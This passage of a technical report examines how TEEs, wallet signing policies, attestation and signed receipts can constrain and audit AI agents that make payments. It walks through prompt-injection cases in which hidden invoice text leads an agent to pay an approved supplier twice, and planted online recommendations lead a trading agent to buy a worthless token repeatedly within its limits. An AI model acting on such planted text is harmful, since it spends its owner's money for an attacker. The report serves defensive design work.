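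The quote was weaker evidence about who wrote the posts. The program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, which passes them on to hosted models, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run the right one. Staff at X or the email provider could also presumably have taken over the account. The lockout was temporary. Seven days after launch, the program was due to print the account's passwords in a log so that the developers could recover the account, and from then on the original quote no longer showed who controlled it.

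### What a wallet's signing code can enforce

Companies now sell wallets that use TEEs to limit what an AI agent can spend. The wallet's key is in a TEE, but the agent usually runs elsewhere and has to request each signature. Turnkey's *agentic wallets* describes a product in which the agent has a login credential but no access to the private key. When the agent requests a payment, code inside the enclave checks the recipient, the amount and other details against the owner's rules, and signs only if the rules allow the payment.

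An intruder who takes over the company's payment application can skip a check that runs there, but not one that runs in the enclave holding the key. Catena, which provides financial accounts for AI agents, previously checked its customers' rules in its own software. In 2026, it announced in *binding policy to money* that Turnkey's enclave now also checks them at the moment of signing.

Other wallets offer similar limits, but their documentation is less clear about where the limits are checked. Coinbase launched its version in February 2026 (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026, *Introducing Agentic Wallets*). Coinbase's *Security* lists verifying credentials, creating keys and signing transactions as tasks of its AWS Nitro enclaves, but not checking spending limits. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, its keys are also in a TEE, but "the service" checks the policy.

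| | Spending limit | Control over payees | Where the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnkey | Per transaction | Owner's list of approved addresses | In the enclave |
| Coinbase | Per transaction and per session | Blocks sanctioned addresses and high-risk transfers | Not specified |
| MetaMask | Total over any 24 hours | Owner's list, in the stricter of two modes | In the wallet service, which may or may not mean the TEE |

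Even a check in the right place can fail if the rules are wrong. Turnkey's *Agentic Wallets*, a set-up guide with the same title as the product overview, gives four sample rules for an agent that trades on Uniswap, an automated cryptocurrency exchange:

- allow the agent to sign transactions from its own wallet;
- allow the agent to send transactions to Uniswap;
- deny any transaction over 0.5 ether;
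- allow transactions over 0.1 ether if a human also approves.

Turnkey refuses any request that no rule allows, and a rule that denies a request overrides one that allows it. If a company installed all four rules, the general permission to sign from the wallet would let the agent send up to 0.5 ether to anyone without human approval, so the Uniswap and human-approval rules would have no effect. To get what the guide seems to intend, the company would have to drop the general permission and let the agent trade on Uniswap without human approval only up to 0.1 ether.

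The 0.5-ether cap also would not stop a payment worth £48,000 in a dollar-backed token. To make such a payment, an agent sends an instruction to the token's contract (the program on the blockchain that records who owns the tokens), usually with no ether attached. Turnkey lets owners write rules about the contents of these instructions, but owners have to know that they need such a rule.

These wallets don't control which software makes the request, so a different model with the same login credential would pass as the original agent. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes preventing this by holding the money in a blockchain wallet contract that rejects any transaction without a quote from the agent's TEE or a signature from an approved enclave. A company could get a similar result with the AWS mechanism by encrypting the agent's login credential and releasing it only to an agent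 with the right measurements.

### Checking the wallet provider

A customer who relies on the signing code also needs to know that the provider is running it. Turnkey at first attested its enclaves only for its own staff, but it now shows customers the evidence. This includes a Boot Proof, which Turnkey's *proofs and verification* describes as a bundle containing the AWS attestation document and a manifest. The manifest identifies the program in the enclave and the group of people who control its deployment. The attestation document contains a hash of the manifest, so the customer can detect whether anyone has substituted another one.

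A program's hash is of little use to a customer who can't connect it to readable source code. Turnkey's *Verifiable Foundations* therefore emphasises reproducible builds, a way of compiling software so that the same source code always produces the same program. An auditor can compile the source and check that the hashes match. But this requires access to the source code, and Turnkey's *our approach* describes releasing more of it as a future plan. Coinbase's security page states that neither Coinbase nor AWS can reach the private keys, but doesn't describe a quote that customers could check.

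### Harmful payments within the limits

Suppose the company in the invoice case moves its supplier payments to such a wallet and limits the agent to paying approved suppliers, up to £50,000 at a time and £100,000 a day. Hidden instructions to pay a thief's account will now fail because the enclave won't sign the payment. But an attacker could hide text claiming that the supplier never received the £48,000 and asking the agent to send it again. The second payment goes to an approved account and stays within both limits. An honest supplier may return the money, but the attacker could be someone who works for the supplier.

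A trading agent is more exposed, because permission to use an exchange can amount to permission to trade with anyone on it. An attacker could create a worthless token, offer it for sale on Uniswap and plant text online that recommends it. If the agent can spend up to 0.1 ether without human approval, it could buy 0.09 ether's worth 80 times and lose 7.2 ether, although every purchase complied with the rules. A limit of 1 ether in any 24 hours, like the one in MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, would restrict it to 11 such purchases in that period. A list of permitted tokens would block the trade, but would also prevent the agent from buying any new token.

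*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) distinguishes between an allowed payee and an appropriate one. Code can check whether an account is on a list, but deciding whether a supplier should receive a particular payment requires judgement, and the paper recommends sending doubtful cases to a human. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) addresses the same problem for signing keys in general, since hardware that protects a key can't determine whether a request to use it is appropriate.

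They offer two remedies. The operator can register a hash of the exact content to be signed before the agent reads anything from outside, so that the system rejects any substitute. If the content doesn't exist yet, a human has to approve it. The company could register a hash for a monthly rent payment, where the landlord and the amount are known in advance, but not for a trade the agent hasn't chosen yet. Having a human approve every trade would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

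### Updates, lost keys and stopping the agent

If a TEE releases a key only to one exact version of a program, a serious bug can force the owner to choose between running faulty code and losing the key. Someone therefore needs the power to approve new versions, and could approve one that leaks the key or ignores the spending limits.

Turnkey divides this power among several people. Turnkey's *Quorum deployments* explains that each operator holds a share of a master secret. When a new enclave starts, the operators can check its attestation before sending their shares, and the enclave can rebuild the secret only once it has enough of them. KMS does the same check automatically. No single employee can deploy altered code, but a large enough group could, deliberately or because it failed to notice a flaw in the new version.

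Recovery procedures can give an intruder another way to access a wallet. Coinbase stores the wallets' private keys encrypted in its database and says that only a developer with the matching "Wallet Secret" can use them. A developer who loses this secret can delete it and generate a new one through Coinbase's website. An intruder who took over the developer's website account might be able to do the same, which is presumably one reason Coinbase recommends two-factor authentication. Nous Research describes a way to recover tee_hee_he's X account but none for the wallet's private key, so any money in the wallet might have been lost if the machine had failed permanently.

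The commercial wallets are easier to stop than tee_hee_he because a human owner stays in charge. A Turnkey customer can delete the agent's login or add a rule that denies every request. The owner's "root" login bypasses the rules, so Turnkey warns customers never to give one to an agent. According to MetaMask's *Trading modes*, switching its wallet to the stricter mode takes effect immediately, but switching to the looser mode requires the owner's approval. None of these measures can reverse a payment the blockchain has confirmed.

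The developers of tee_hee_he had no such controls, but they could turn off the one machine it ran on. If they had given copies of the program and its key to several independent hosts, no single person could have shut it down. X could still have made it less effective by suspending its account, and exchanges could have done so by refusing to deal with its wallet, but only if they had known about the problem and been willing to act.

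An operator can prove that it can't spend an agent's money and still be able to stop the agent. The signing code could accept a stop order from a named person without giving that person any way to make a payment, and outsiders could confirm this from the code and the attestation quote. The stop order should also determine what happens to the remaining money, for example by sending it to an account the owner chose at the start.

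## Proving who holds the machine: BuilderNet and forged attestations

A transaction on the Ethereum blockchain takes effect when someone includes it in a block, a batch of transactions in a fixed order. Specialised companies called block builders assemble most blocks, and they see orders before those orders take effect. If an AI trading agent sends an order to buy 5,000 tokens while the price is $10, a dishonest builder can buy first, which pushes the price to $10.10, and then sell after the agent's purchase. The agent's owner pays $500 more and may never find out why.

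BuilderNet is a network of block builders that run inside TEEs so that their operators can't do this. When it launched in 2024, two parties were building about 90% of Ethereum's blocks, according to BuilderNet. The first operators were Beaverbuild, Nethermind and Flashbots, whose developers had worked on tee_hee_he. Each runs the same open-source program in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor. Traders and wallets check a machine's attestation before sending the machine encrypted orders.

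BuilderNet's *Verifiable system integrity* explains that the network publishes a list of approved measurements and that anyone can compile the software to confirm them. A trader can therefore check that a machine runs code that keeps orders private. But BuilderNet's machines share orders with each other, so an operator who could fake one machine's attestation might be able to read orders sent to all of them.

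### The 2025 findings and the replies

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge valid attestations for Intel and AMD TEEs. SecurityWeek reported that this also undermined Nvidia GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's quote.

One of the systems the researchers tested was a BuilderNet machine. Flashbots replied in October 2025 that it was a laboratory copy, not part of the live network, and that the network's design had anticipated such attacks. BuilderNet admits only approved operators, who must use approved cloud providers. It checks each machine's internet address against a list as well as its attestation, so a forged attestation alone would not have been enough to join.

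The chip makers don't plan to fix the problem in current products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because physical attacks are outside the product's scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on scope. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed with this scope in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves are supposed to address.

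Flashbots' reply seems fair, but it means that BuilderNet's safety depended partly on lists that people maintain. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, found that every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or started to.

An ordinary quote identifies the processor and the software but looks the same whether the server is in a Google data centre or someone's garage. A company that rents a server from Google knows where it is because they have a contract, but the company's customers, bank and supervisor have no such contract. Several groups have therefore designed ways to add evidence of who controls the machine, which Flashbots calls "proof of cloud".

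### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the CPU's quote with a second quote from a TPM that the data centre's owner has certified. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes how it works on a physical server that one customer rents:

1. As the server starts, it records measurements of its early start-up code, its operating system and the program that provides virtual TPMs. These go into the physical TPM's registers.
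2. The TPM creates an attestation key that works only if the registers hold approved values. The data centre's owner issues a certificate that vouches for the TPM.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its own quote.
4. The verifier sends fresh nonces and collects both quotes. It checks that the hash matches the TPM's key, that measurements common to both quotes agree, and that the certificates lead back to Intel and the data centre's owner.

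DCEA is meant to catch an operator who runs the virtual machine in a basement and forwards a TPM quote from a genuine cloud server. The virtual machine's quote would contain the hash of a different key, so the two quotes wouldn't match. The verifier can also set a time limit for replies, which makes it easier to notice when a quote has been forwarded over a long distance.

This version of DCEA also covers the host's software. That is useful because a modified hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, can sometimes infer secrets from a TEE without physical tampering. On an ordinary cloud virtual machine, the provider manages the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so the customer has to trust the provider to run them properly.

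Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and proved in a formal model that the design resists relayed quotes even if the host's software is malicious. The proof assumes that the data centre's owner protects the hardware and issues honest certificates. The main practical obstacle is that many cloud providers don't offer customers both access to a TPM and measured start-up, which DCEA requires. AMD's processors also lack some of the registers that DCEA needs.

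### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler because it needs no TPM. The owner of a server signs a statement that the server belongs to it, and a verifier matches this statement to the server's quote. The process has four steps:

1. A cloud provider records the permanent ID of every processor it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it generates a second ID for the whole machine. Intel signs a manifest that links this ID to the processors inside.
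3. The provider checks that the processors are in its inventory and signs an endorsement, which names the owner of the machine with that ID.
4. The verifier finds the machine's ID in the attestation evidence and looks for an endorsement with the same ID. If there is one, it reports the names of the owner and of whoever signed the endorsement.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a format that lets one organisation sign on behalf of another. A bank therefore needs its own list of acceptable owners and signers. Without one, it could accept a correctly signed endorsement from a company it has no reason to trust.

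The weak point comes after a server leaves the data centre. The provider should factory-reset the machine before selling it, which gives it a new ID that no old endorsement matches. If the provider forgets, the old endorsement still works. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default.

For example, an endorsement issued in June 2026 would normally last until June 2031. If the provider sold the server in June 2027 without resetting it, the buyer could pass it off as a cloud machine for four years. The provider could revoke the certificate it used to sign the endorsement, but that would also invalidate every other endorsement signed with it. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods. Monthly endorsements would give the buyer at most a month, and a provider could probably automate the renewals.

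Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements, but the format is still an Internet-Draft, dated July 23, 2026. Operators have to distribute endorsements separately from quotes. Intel plans to include them in the quote, but Flashbots knew of no date for this. A POE also doesn't cover the hypervisor, so it would not reveal changes made to the hypervisor by an insider at the cloud provider.

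### TEE Anchor

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a similar system that doesn't depend on one chip maker. Any organisation can certify its own machines, including a bank:

1. An administrator obtains a quote or manufacturer's certificate from each machine, checks it and extracts the processor's unique ID.
2. The organisation signs a certificate that contains this ID and publishes it.
3. A verifier first carries out ordinary attestation. It then checks the organisation's certificate and compares the ID in it with the ID in the attestation evidence.

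An attacker who extracts the attestation key from a server in a basement can forge a quote, but the comparison will fail. The manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's ID, and no bank or cloud provider has issued a certificate for that ID.

If the organisation sells a machine or suspects tampering, it can add the machine's certificate to its own revocation list without waiting for Intel or AMD. This makes withdrawal easier than with a POE, but verifiers have to check the list. Forgetting to revoke a certificate has much the same effect as forgetting a factory reset.

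Sakurai's open-source prototype added about 5 milliseconds to attestation on Intel machines. Sakurai cites 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM's quote and 550 for a physical one in DCEA. The prototype also supports AMD's and Arm's TEEs, but Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware was available. Sakurai reports no deployment in the September 2026 paper and lists one as future work.

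| | DCEA | POE | TEE Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the machine? | The data centre's owner, through the TPM's certificate | The owner or someone signing for it | Any organisation that manages the machine |
| Does it check the host's software? | Yes, on rented physical servers | No | No |
| Which processors? | Intel in the prototype | Intel | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Status in 2026 | Research prototype | Draft format with working tools | Research prototype |

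All three depend on the owner's records. *Mind the Gap*, a short workshop paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, describes proof of cloud as a "point-in-time snapshot" because a dishonest employee could remove an endorsed server from the building and keep using it. None of these systems measures where the server is. Estimating its location from signal delays is a separate technique.

### What Google Cloud, Azure and AWS vouch for

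The three largest cloud providers already offer some evidence that a virtual machine runs on their hardware, and Google's is the newest. When the Ritual developer compared the providers in 2026, an Intel quote from a Google server contained nothing that linked it to Google. Google has since opened a public registry where a verifier can look up the processor ID from a quote to check whether the processor belongs to Google. Flashbots has added this check to its verification software, but would prefer POEs because any hosting company could issue them.

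| Provider | Evidence that the machine is the provider's | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | A public registry of processor IDs | Google's start-up firmware, which Google signs but whose source code it doesn't publish |
| Azure | A Microsoft certificate for the virtual TPM | A layer of Microsoft software under the customer's operating system |
| AWS Nitro | AWS's signature on the attestation document | AWS's hardware and isolation software |

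Google leaves Intel's quote largely unchanged, so a verifier gets evidence from two companies. On Azure, Intel's quote covers Microsoft's layer, while the virtual TPM measures the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published its layer's source code, but a customer can't confirm that the running copy matches it.

AWS provides the simplest evidence to check, a single document with a single chain of signatures, but AWS is the only company vouching for it. The Ritual developer doesn't count Nitro as a hardware TEE because it doesn't encrypt memory, and warns that Nitro doesn't protect against an AWS insider with physical access.

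These differences may not matter much to a bank that already trusts its cloud provider, but they matter more when the bank has to convince someone else. A bank that wants to use Google's registry as evidence in a dispute should find out whether Google signs the reply, because an unsigned reply would leave the bank with only its own record of what the registry returned.

### When the operator owns the data centre

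Proof of cloud treats the owner of the data centre as a neutral party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with a customer's server. That argument is much weaker when the owner is the organisation under audit, such as a large bank that runs its trading agent in its own building or a cloud company that runs agents to manage its own money.

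Such a bank could truthfully endorse its own server. The endorsement would show a supervisor that the bank physically controls the machine and so might be able to forge the machine's quotes. TEE Anchor's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines.

Attestation would still protect the bank against outside intruders and its own administrators who can't enter the data centre. To convince the supervisor, the bank would need help from someone it doesn't control. The simplest solution may be to move the agent to an independent cloud provider. Renting space in another company's building wouldn't be enough if the bank's staff could still open the server.

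An outside auditor could vouch for the server instead. A POE's signer need not be the server's owner, so the auditor could inspect the machine, seal its case and sign an endorsement that expired after a few weeks. The auditor would also have to return unannounced to check the seal. Bronk and colleagues don't propose this use, but the format would allow it.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain companies, already uses witnesses. At its first ceremony, members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, according to zkVerify (2025). The alliance plans a shared registry in which new entries need a majority vote. Sending witnesses to every server would be expensive for a large data centre, and witnesses can't vouch for what happens after they leave.

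The bank could also have several independent operators run the same program and compare the results. One honest operator would be enough to expose a false result. This would work better for a simple program that checks payments against fixed limits than for a language model, whose answers can vary between runs. Each extra operator would also hold another copy of the data, which would increase the risk of a leak. BuilderNet faces this problem with its shared orders.

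In the invoice case, a company that runs its agent in its own server room might forge the attestation quote, but it could not forge the bank's records. When the operator controls the hardware, an auditor should therefore give more weight to records from the other side of a transaction.

In the longer term, chips might protect their keys even from their owners. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest deriving keys from tiny physical differences between chips instead of storing them, and using designs that outsiders can inspect. The Ritual developer expects this to take years.

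### Replacing keys and signature schemes

Knowing who owns a server doesn't help if its attestation key has been compromised. If someone steals one machine's key, the manufacturer can revoke that machine's certificate. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes the service from which verifiers download certificates and revocation lists. But Intel can revoke a certificate only after learning of the theft, which the thief has good reason to conceal.

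Losing a key that many chips share would be worse, because revoking it would also cut off honest owners. In March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies posted that he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from an older Intel platform. Intel (2026) replied that the work appeared to extend earlier research and that the machines involved lacked its latest fixes.

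Revocation can't fix a signature scheme that has become unsafe. Intel's attestation uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), according to Intel's *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands*, and POEs use a version of it too. ECDSA is secure only as long as nobody can work out a private key from its public key, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do. An attacker with one could forge Intel's certificates and produce quotes for servers that don't exist, without physical access to a data centre. Post-quantum signature schemes are designed to resist such computers. The US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and its draft transition plan would disallow ECDSA after 2035.

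How easily an operator can switch schemes depends on where the hardware uses the old one. Rezabek and colleagues explain that on Intel servers, small protected programs create the attestation key and sign the quotes. Intel could probably update these programs to use a new scheme and issue new certificates, but verifiers would need updates too. POE's current format permits only one signature algorithm, so it would presumably need a new version.

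An update can't change code or keys that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in a chip. Some chips use such code to check the signature on the first piece of firmware. If attackers learn to forge the only kind of signature the code accepts, they could get the chip to run their own firmware, and the owner might have to replace the chip. Nvidia's GPUs may have a similar limitation, since each one has an identity key burned into its fuses. Before buying a server it expects to use for five years, a bank should ask the supplier which parts can move to a post-quantum scheme.

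### Keeping old quotes verifiable

Financial firms often have to keep records for several years, which may be longer than a signature scheme remains secure. Suppose a bank stores a signed quote in 2026 to show which software made a payment, and someone learns to forge that type of signature in 2030. A valid signature would then no longer prove that the quote is genuine, because a forger could sign a fake quote dated 2026.

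Anchoring can solve this problem if the bank does it early enough. In 2026, the bank can put the hashes of its quotes in a Merkle tree and deposit the root with an outside auditor. A quote forged in 2030 won't be in that tree. The proof relies on the hash function and the auditor's copy of the root, so it still holds if the signature scheme is broken. Anchoring can't help if somebody could already forge quotes in 2026, because the tree would include the forgery too.

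The bank could also ask an outside timestamping service to sign the root with a post-quantum scheme. ML-DSA, one of the schemes in NIST's 2024 standards, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common form of ECDSA. One signature on the root covers every quote, whereas signing a million quotes separately would produce at least 2.4 gigabytes of signatures.

A quote is of little use without the material needed to check it, so the bank should also store the nonce, the event log, the reference values, the certificates, any proof of ownership and the revocation lists from the same day. Otherwise, an investigator in 2032 might find that the provider had revoked the server's certificate but not know whether it did so because it sold the server in 2028 or because someone had stolen the key before the payment.

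## Payments made by AI agents: what banks and supervisors want recorded

In September 2026 six banks called for purchases by AI shopping agents to carry an auditable record. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), the record should cover:

- what the customer asked the agent to do;
- what authority the customer granted;
- what happened before and after the payment.

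The six banks appear to include Bank of America and Capital One, since *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) names both among the large banks that published principles for agentic commerce (shopping by AI agents). *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports the banks' concern that such shopping is outpacing consumer protections and could expose card details.

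A bank normally sees the shop's name, the amount and the date of a card payment. When an AI agent makes the payment, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a pair of running shoes once they cost less than $150. A week later she finds a charge of $165 on her debit card and asks the bank for her money back. The charge has several possible explanations, and each needs different evidence:

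| What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The shoes cost $140 and delivery cost $25, but she meant $150 in total | Her instruction and the exact limit she approved |
| The agent misread the price | The shop's offer as the agent received it |
| The shop charged more than it had quoted | The shop's signed offer, next to the charge |
| A thief gave the instruction | Evidence of which person and device approved it |
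| She changed her mind | An instruction, an offer and a charge that all agree |

The agent's operator has evidence of the customer's instruction, the shop has evidence of its offer, and the bank has evidence of the charge. If the operator alone compiles the record of a payment, it can leave out its agent's mistake. The record is much more useful if the customer has signed the instruction and the shop has signed the offer.

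### How payment schemes record a customer's authority

Google released its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 as an open extension to protocols that agents already use to exchange messages with each other and with outside tools. AP2 relies on signed documents that Google calls mandates. The launch version works roughly like this:

1. The shop signs a cart that lists the items and the price.
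2. If the customer is present, she checks the cart and signs it too. Her key is usually in the secure hardware of her phone or computer.
3. If she will be away when the agent buys, she signs an intent mandate in advance. It sets limits, such as the type of product, the price and an expiry date.
4. A separate payment mandate informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the customer was present.

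The shoe purchase would need an intent mandate, which could settle the argument about delivery if it were worded precisely. But the agent drafts the mandate, including a restatement of what it understood the customer to want. If the draft reads "shoes under $150", it is no clearer about delivery than her request was. A customer who approves the draft without reading it also signs any misunderstanding it contains.

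Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly helps shops tell approved agents from malicious bots. The agent's operator signs each web request with a private key, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. The signature covers the shop's web address, the time and a nonce, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it at another shop or on another day. The signature identifies the agent, but it isn't evidence of what the customer authorized, such as a $150 spending limit.

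Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. The network can then recognise a payment as an agent's and reject the token if somebody else presents it. In 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, which creates a signed record of what the customer authorised. The launch versions of the three schemes compare as follows:

| | AP2 | Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent Pay |
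|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | A signed cart or set of limits | A signed web request | A token tied to one agent |
| Who provides it? | The shop and the customer | The agent's operator | Mastercard |
| Who holds the secret? | The customer, usually in her device | The agent's operator | The operator holds the token, and Mastercard links it to the card |
| Does it attest the agent's software? | No | No | No |

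AP2 comes closest to hardware attestation, because the customer's device can provide evidence that the customer approved the purchase. But that evidence covers only the device, and the agent usually runs on a server. If the operator swapped the model on that server, every mandate and signature would still be valid. A bank that wanted to detect the swap would need an attestation quote from the server, tied to the payment as in Sokolov's experiment.

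The schemes are still changing. Visa and Mastercard released more products for managing agent risk in September 2026 and are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). Both have also joined a new standards group. An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* expects competing standards to converge eventually, because they raise the industry's costs and undermine trust. Until then, the record a bank receives may vary by purchase, from a detailed mandate to little more than a token.

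### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors have said a good deal about who is responsible for AI agents, but much less about what form the records should take.

| | Status | Logs | Tamper-evident logs or hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Suggestions for brokers | Suggests logging prompts and outputs, and tracking agents' actions | No requirement |
| FCA's statements of October and November 2026 | A planned framework, and expectations under existing rules | No requirement reported | No requirement reported |
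| OCC's 2026 framework | A guide for examiners | Includes auditability, but sets no binding duty | No requirement |

In its December 2025 report, FINRA warns that an agent's many steps can make an outcome hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. The report doesn't add to brokers' legal duties, but the ordinary record-keeping rules still apply.

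The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework for agentic finance covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). These subjects overlap heavily with the six banks' list, so the framework could eventually lead to rules on records.

The FCA's November statement went into more detail, according to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplies it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs. Firms should also prepare for customers who send agents of their own, by working out:

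- how to tell that they are dealing with an agent;
- what consents are in place and what the agent may do;
- how the customer can get help if something goes wrong;
- whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability would follow.

A firm could hardly answer the second of these without some record of the customer's consent. But Albu doesn't report any instruction to keep logs in a particular form, or any mention of attestation.

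The framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the US, uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, so it covers ordinary systems already in use. It advises examiners to focus on what could go wrong instead of how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

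The OCC's supervisory framework has sixteen components, including documentation and auditability. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is for, who can invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a human has to step in. The summary also states that the framework creates no enforceable standards. The framework therefore can't require a bank to use hash chains or attestation quotes, even if an examiner might find them useful.

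Examiners can influence banks without a formal rule. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) relays one lawyer's advice that banks document what each AI tool may do, what customer data it can reach and who can shut it down.

A bank could have all those documents and still be unable to explain the $165 charge. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that organisations often discover this only after a failure. The paper compares four kinds of decision system and finds that decisions made by fixed rules are the easiest to reconstruct and those made by AI agents the hardest. With agents, many steps contribute to one decision, the evidence is scattered and it is unclear who was responsible.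 The argument is analytical rather than based on a count of real failures, but it fits the shoe purchase well.

### Receipts signed by the receiving party

The companies that an agent deals with can supply evidence that its operator doesn't control. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt for what it received and how it responded. Most tools for monitoring agents instead collect records from the agent's own software or from its operator's systems. Figuera's comparison of existing systems shows how much they differ in who signs:

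| System | Who signs the record? |
|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The platform that runs the agent |
| Pipelock | A separate program that the operator runs |
| Attested Intelligence | A proxy under the operator's control |
| Signet | The server that receives the call can sign its response |
| Sello, Figuera's own protocol | The service that receives the call |

Signet comes closest to Sello but doesn't publish its receipts in a public log. In Sello, the shoe purchase would go through these steps:

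1. The customer, whom Figuera calls the owner, has a pair of encryption keys. The agent gets a signed authorisation token that contains her public key.
2. The agent orders the shoes and presents the token to the shop.
3. The shop checks the token's signature and extracts her public key. The agent can't substitute another key without invalidating the signature.
4. The shop writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, a hash of the order and a hash of its reply.
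5. The shop encrypts the receipt so that only the customer can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log.
6. The customer searches the log for receipts that carry the hash of her token. She checks the shop's signature and decrypts the receipt.

The log is a Merkle tree, and independent witnesses also sign its root. This makes it harder for whoever runs the log to show different versions to different people.

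Such receipts can expose omissions. Suppose the agent bought the shoes for $165 and then, by mistake, a second pair from another shop for $155. The operator deletes the second order from its log before showing the log to the customer. If both shops use Sello, she will find two receipts in the public log and only one order in the operator's log. Her bank statement would also show the second payment, but receipts can cover actions that no bank sees, such as changing the delivery address or giving a shop her date of birth.

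A missing receipt is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have called the service or the service may not issue receipts. Figuera also distinguishes between proving that a receipt is in the log and proving that a search has found all of them, since a search that returns two receipts doesn't rule out a third. The customer also needs to know about every token issued for her agent, because she searches by token.

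Receipts don't record what the agent chose not to do. If it ignored a cheaper pair without contacting the shop that sold them, nobody could have signed a receipt. Figuera calls this kind of gap the suppression attack and doesn't claim to solve it. The VeritasChain log has a similar gap when a firm leaves out a warning that only its own algorithm received.

The receiving party may also be dishonest. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services is honest, but concedes that services could collude with the operator. A shop also has money at stake, and could sign a receipt for two items when the agent ordered one. The agent should therefore sign its order as well. The shop can't forge that signature, and the hash in the shop's receipt should match the signed order. An investigator could then compare signed records from both sides instead of relying on one.

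Figuera also deals with stolen keys. A thief who obtains a shop's signing key on Friday could create a receipt dated Tuesday, before the theft. Sello therefore checks whether the key was still valid when the log accepted the receipt. If the shop revokes the key on Friday evening and the forged receipt enters the log on Saturday, the customer's software will reject it.

The main obstacle is persuading services to issue receipts. Figuera admits that they currently have no reason to, since they would bear the cost while the agent's owner got the benefit. A shop might issue receipts if they helped it win disputes. A bank or card network could also make receipts a condition of accepting agents' payments, though neither the six banks nor the card networks appear to have proposed that.

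### Records held by an independent custodian

An independent custodian, such as an auditor or a card network, could hold copies of the records instead. Unlike anchoring, this preserves the contents of a record even if the operator deletes it or goes out of business.

The operator shouldn't be the custodian's only source of records, because it may not deposit all of them. Suppose an operator deposits 996 payment records for November, and the customers' banks report 1,000 payments by the operator's agents. The custodian can compare the two lists and find the four payments missing from the operator's records. It could check other actions the same way if the services that received them also deposited receipts.

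As with anchoring, the operator can alter its records until it deposits them with the custodian. The bank would therefore do better to release the money only after the operator has deposited them, much as Proof of Execution makes the agent wait for a recorder's acknowledgement. That would delay payments and block them whenever the custodian was offline, so a bank might apply the rule only to large payments.

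Sello's public log does part of this job by storing encrypted receipts outside the operator's control. The receipts contain only hashes of the order and the reply, so someone else has to keep the originals. A customer who loses her private key can't read her old receipts, and Figuera leaves key backup out of the first version.

A custodian's independence also depends on who pays it. A custodian paid by the agent's operator may be slow to report missing records. The customer's bank has less reason to protect the operator, but it also has an interest in the outcome because it may have to refund the customer. A neutral custodian would probably need a contract with all of these parties and a duty to report mismatches to each.

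### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

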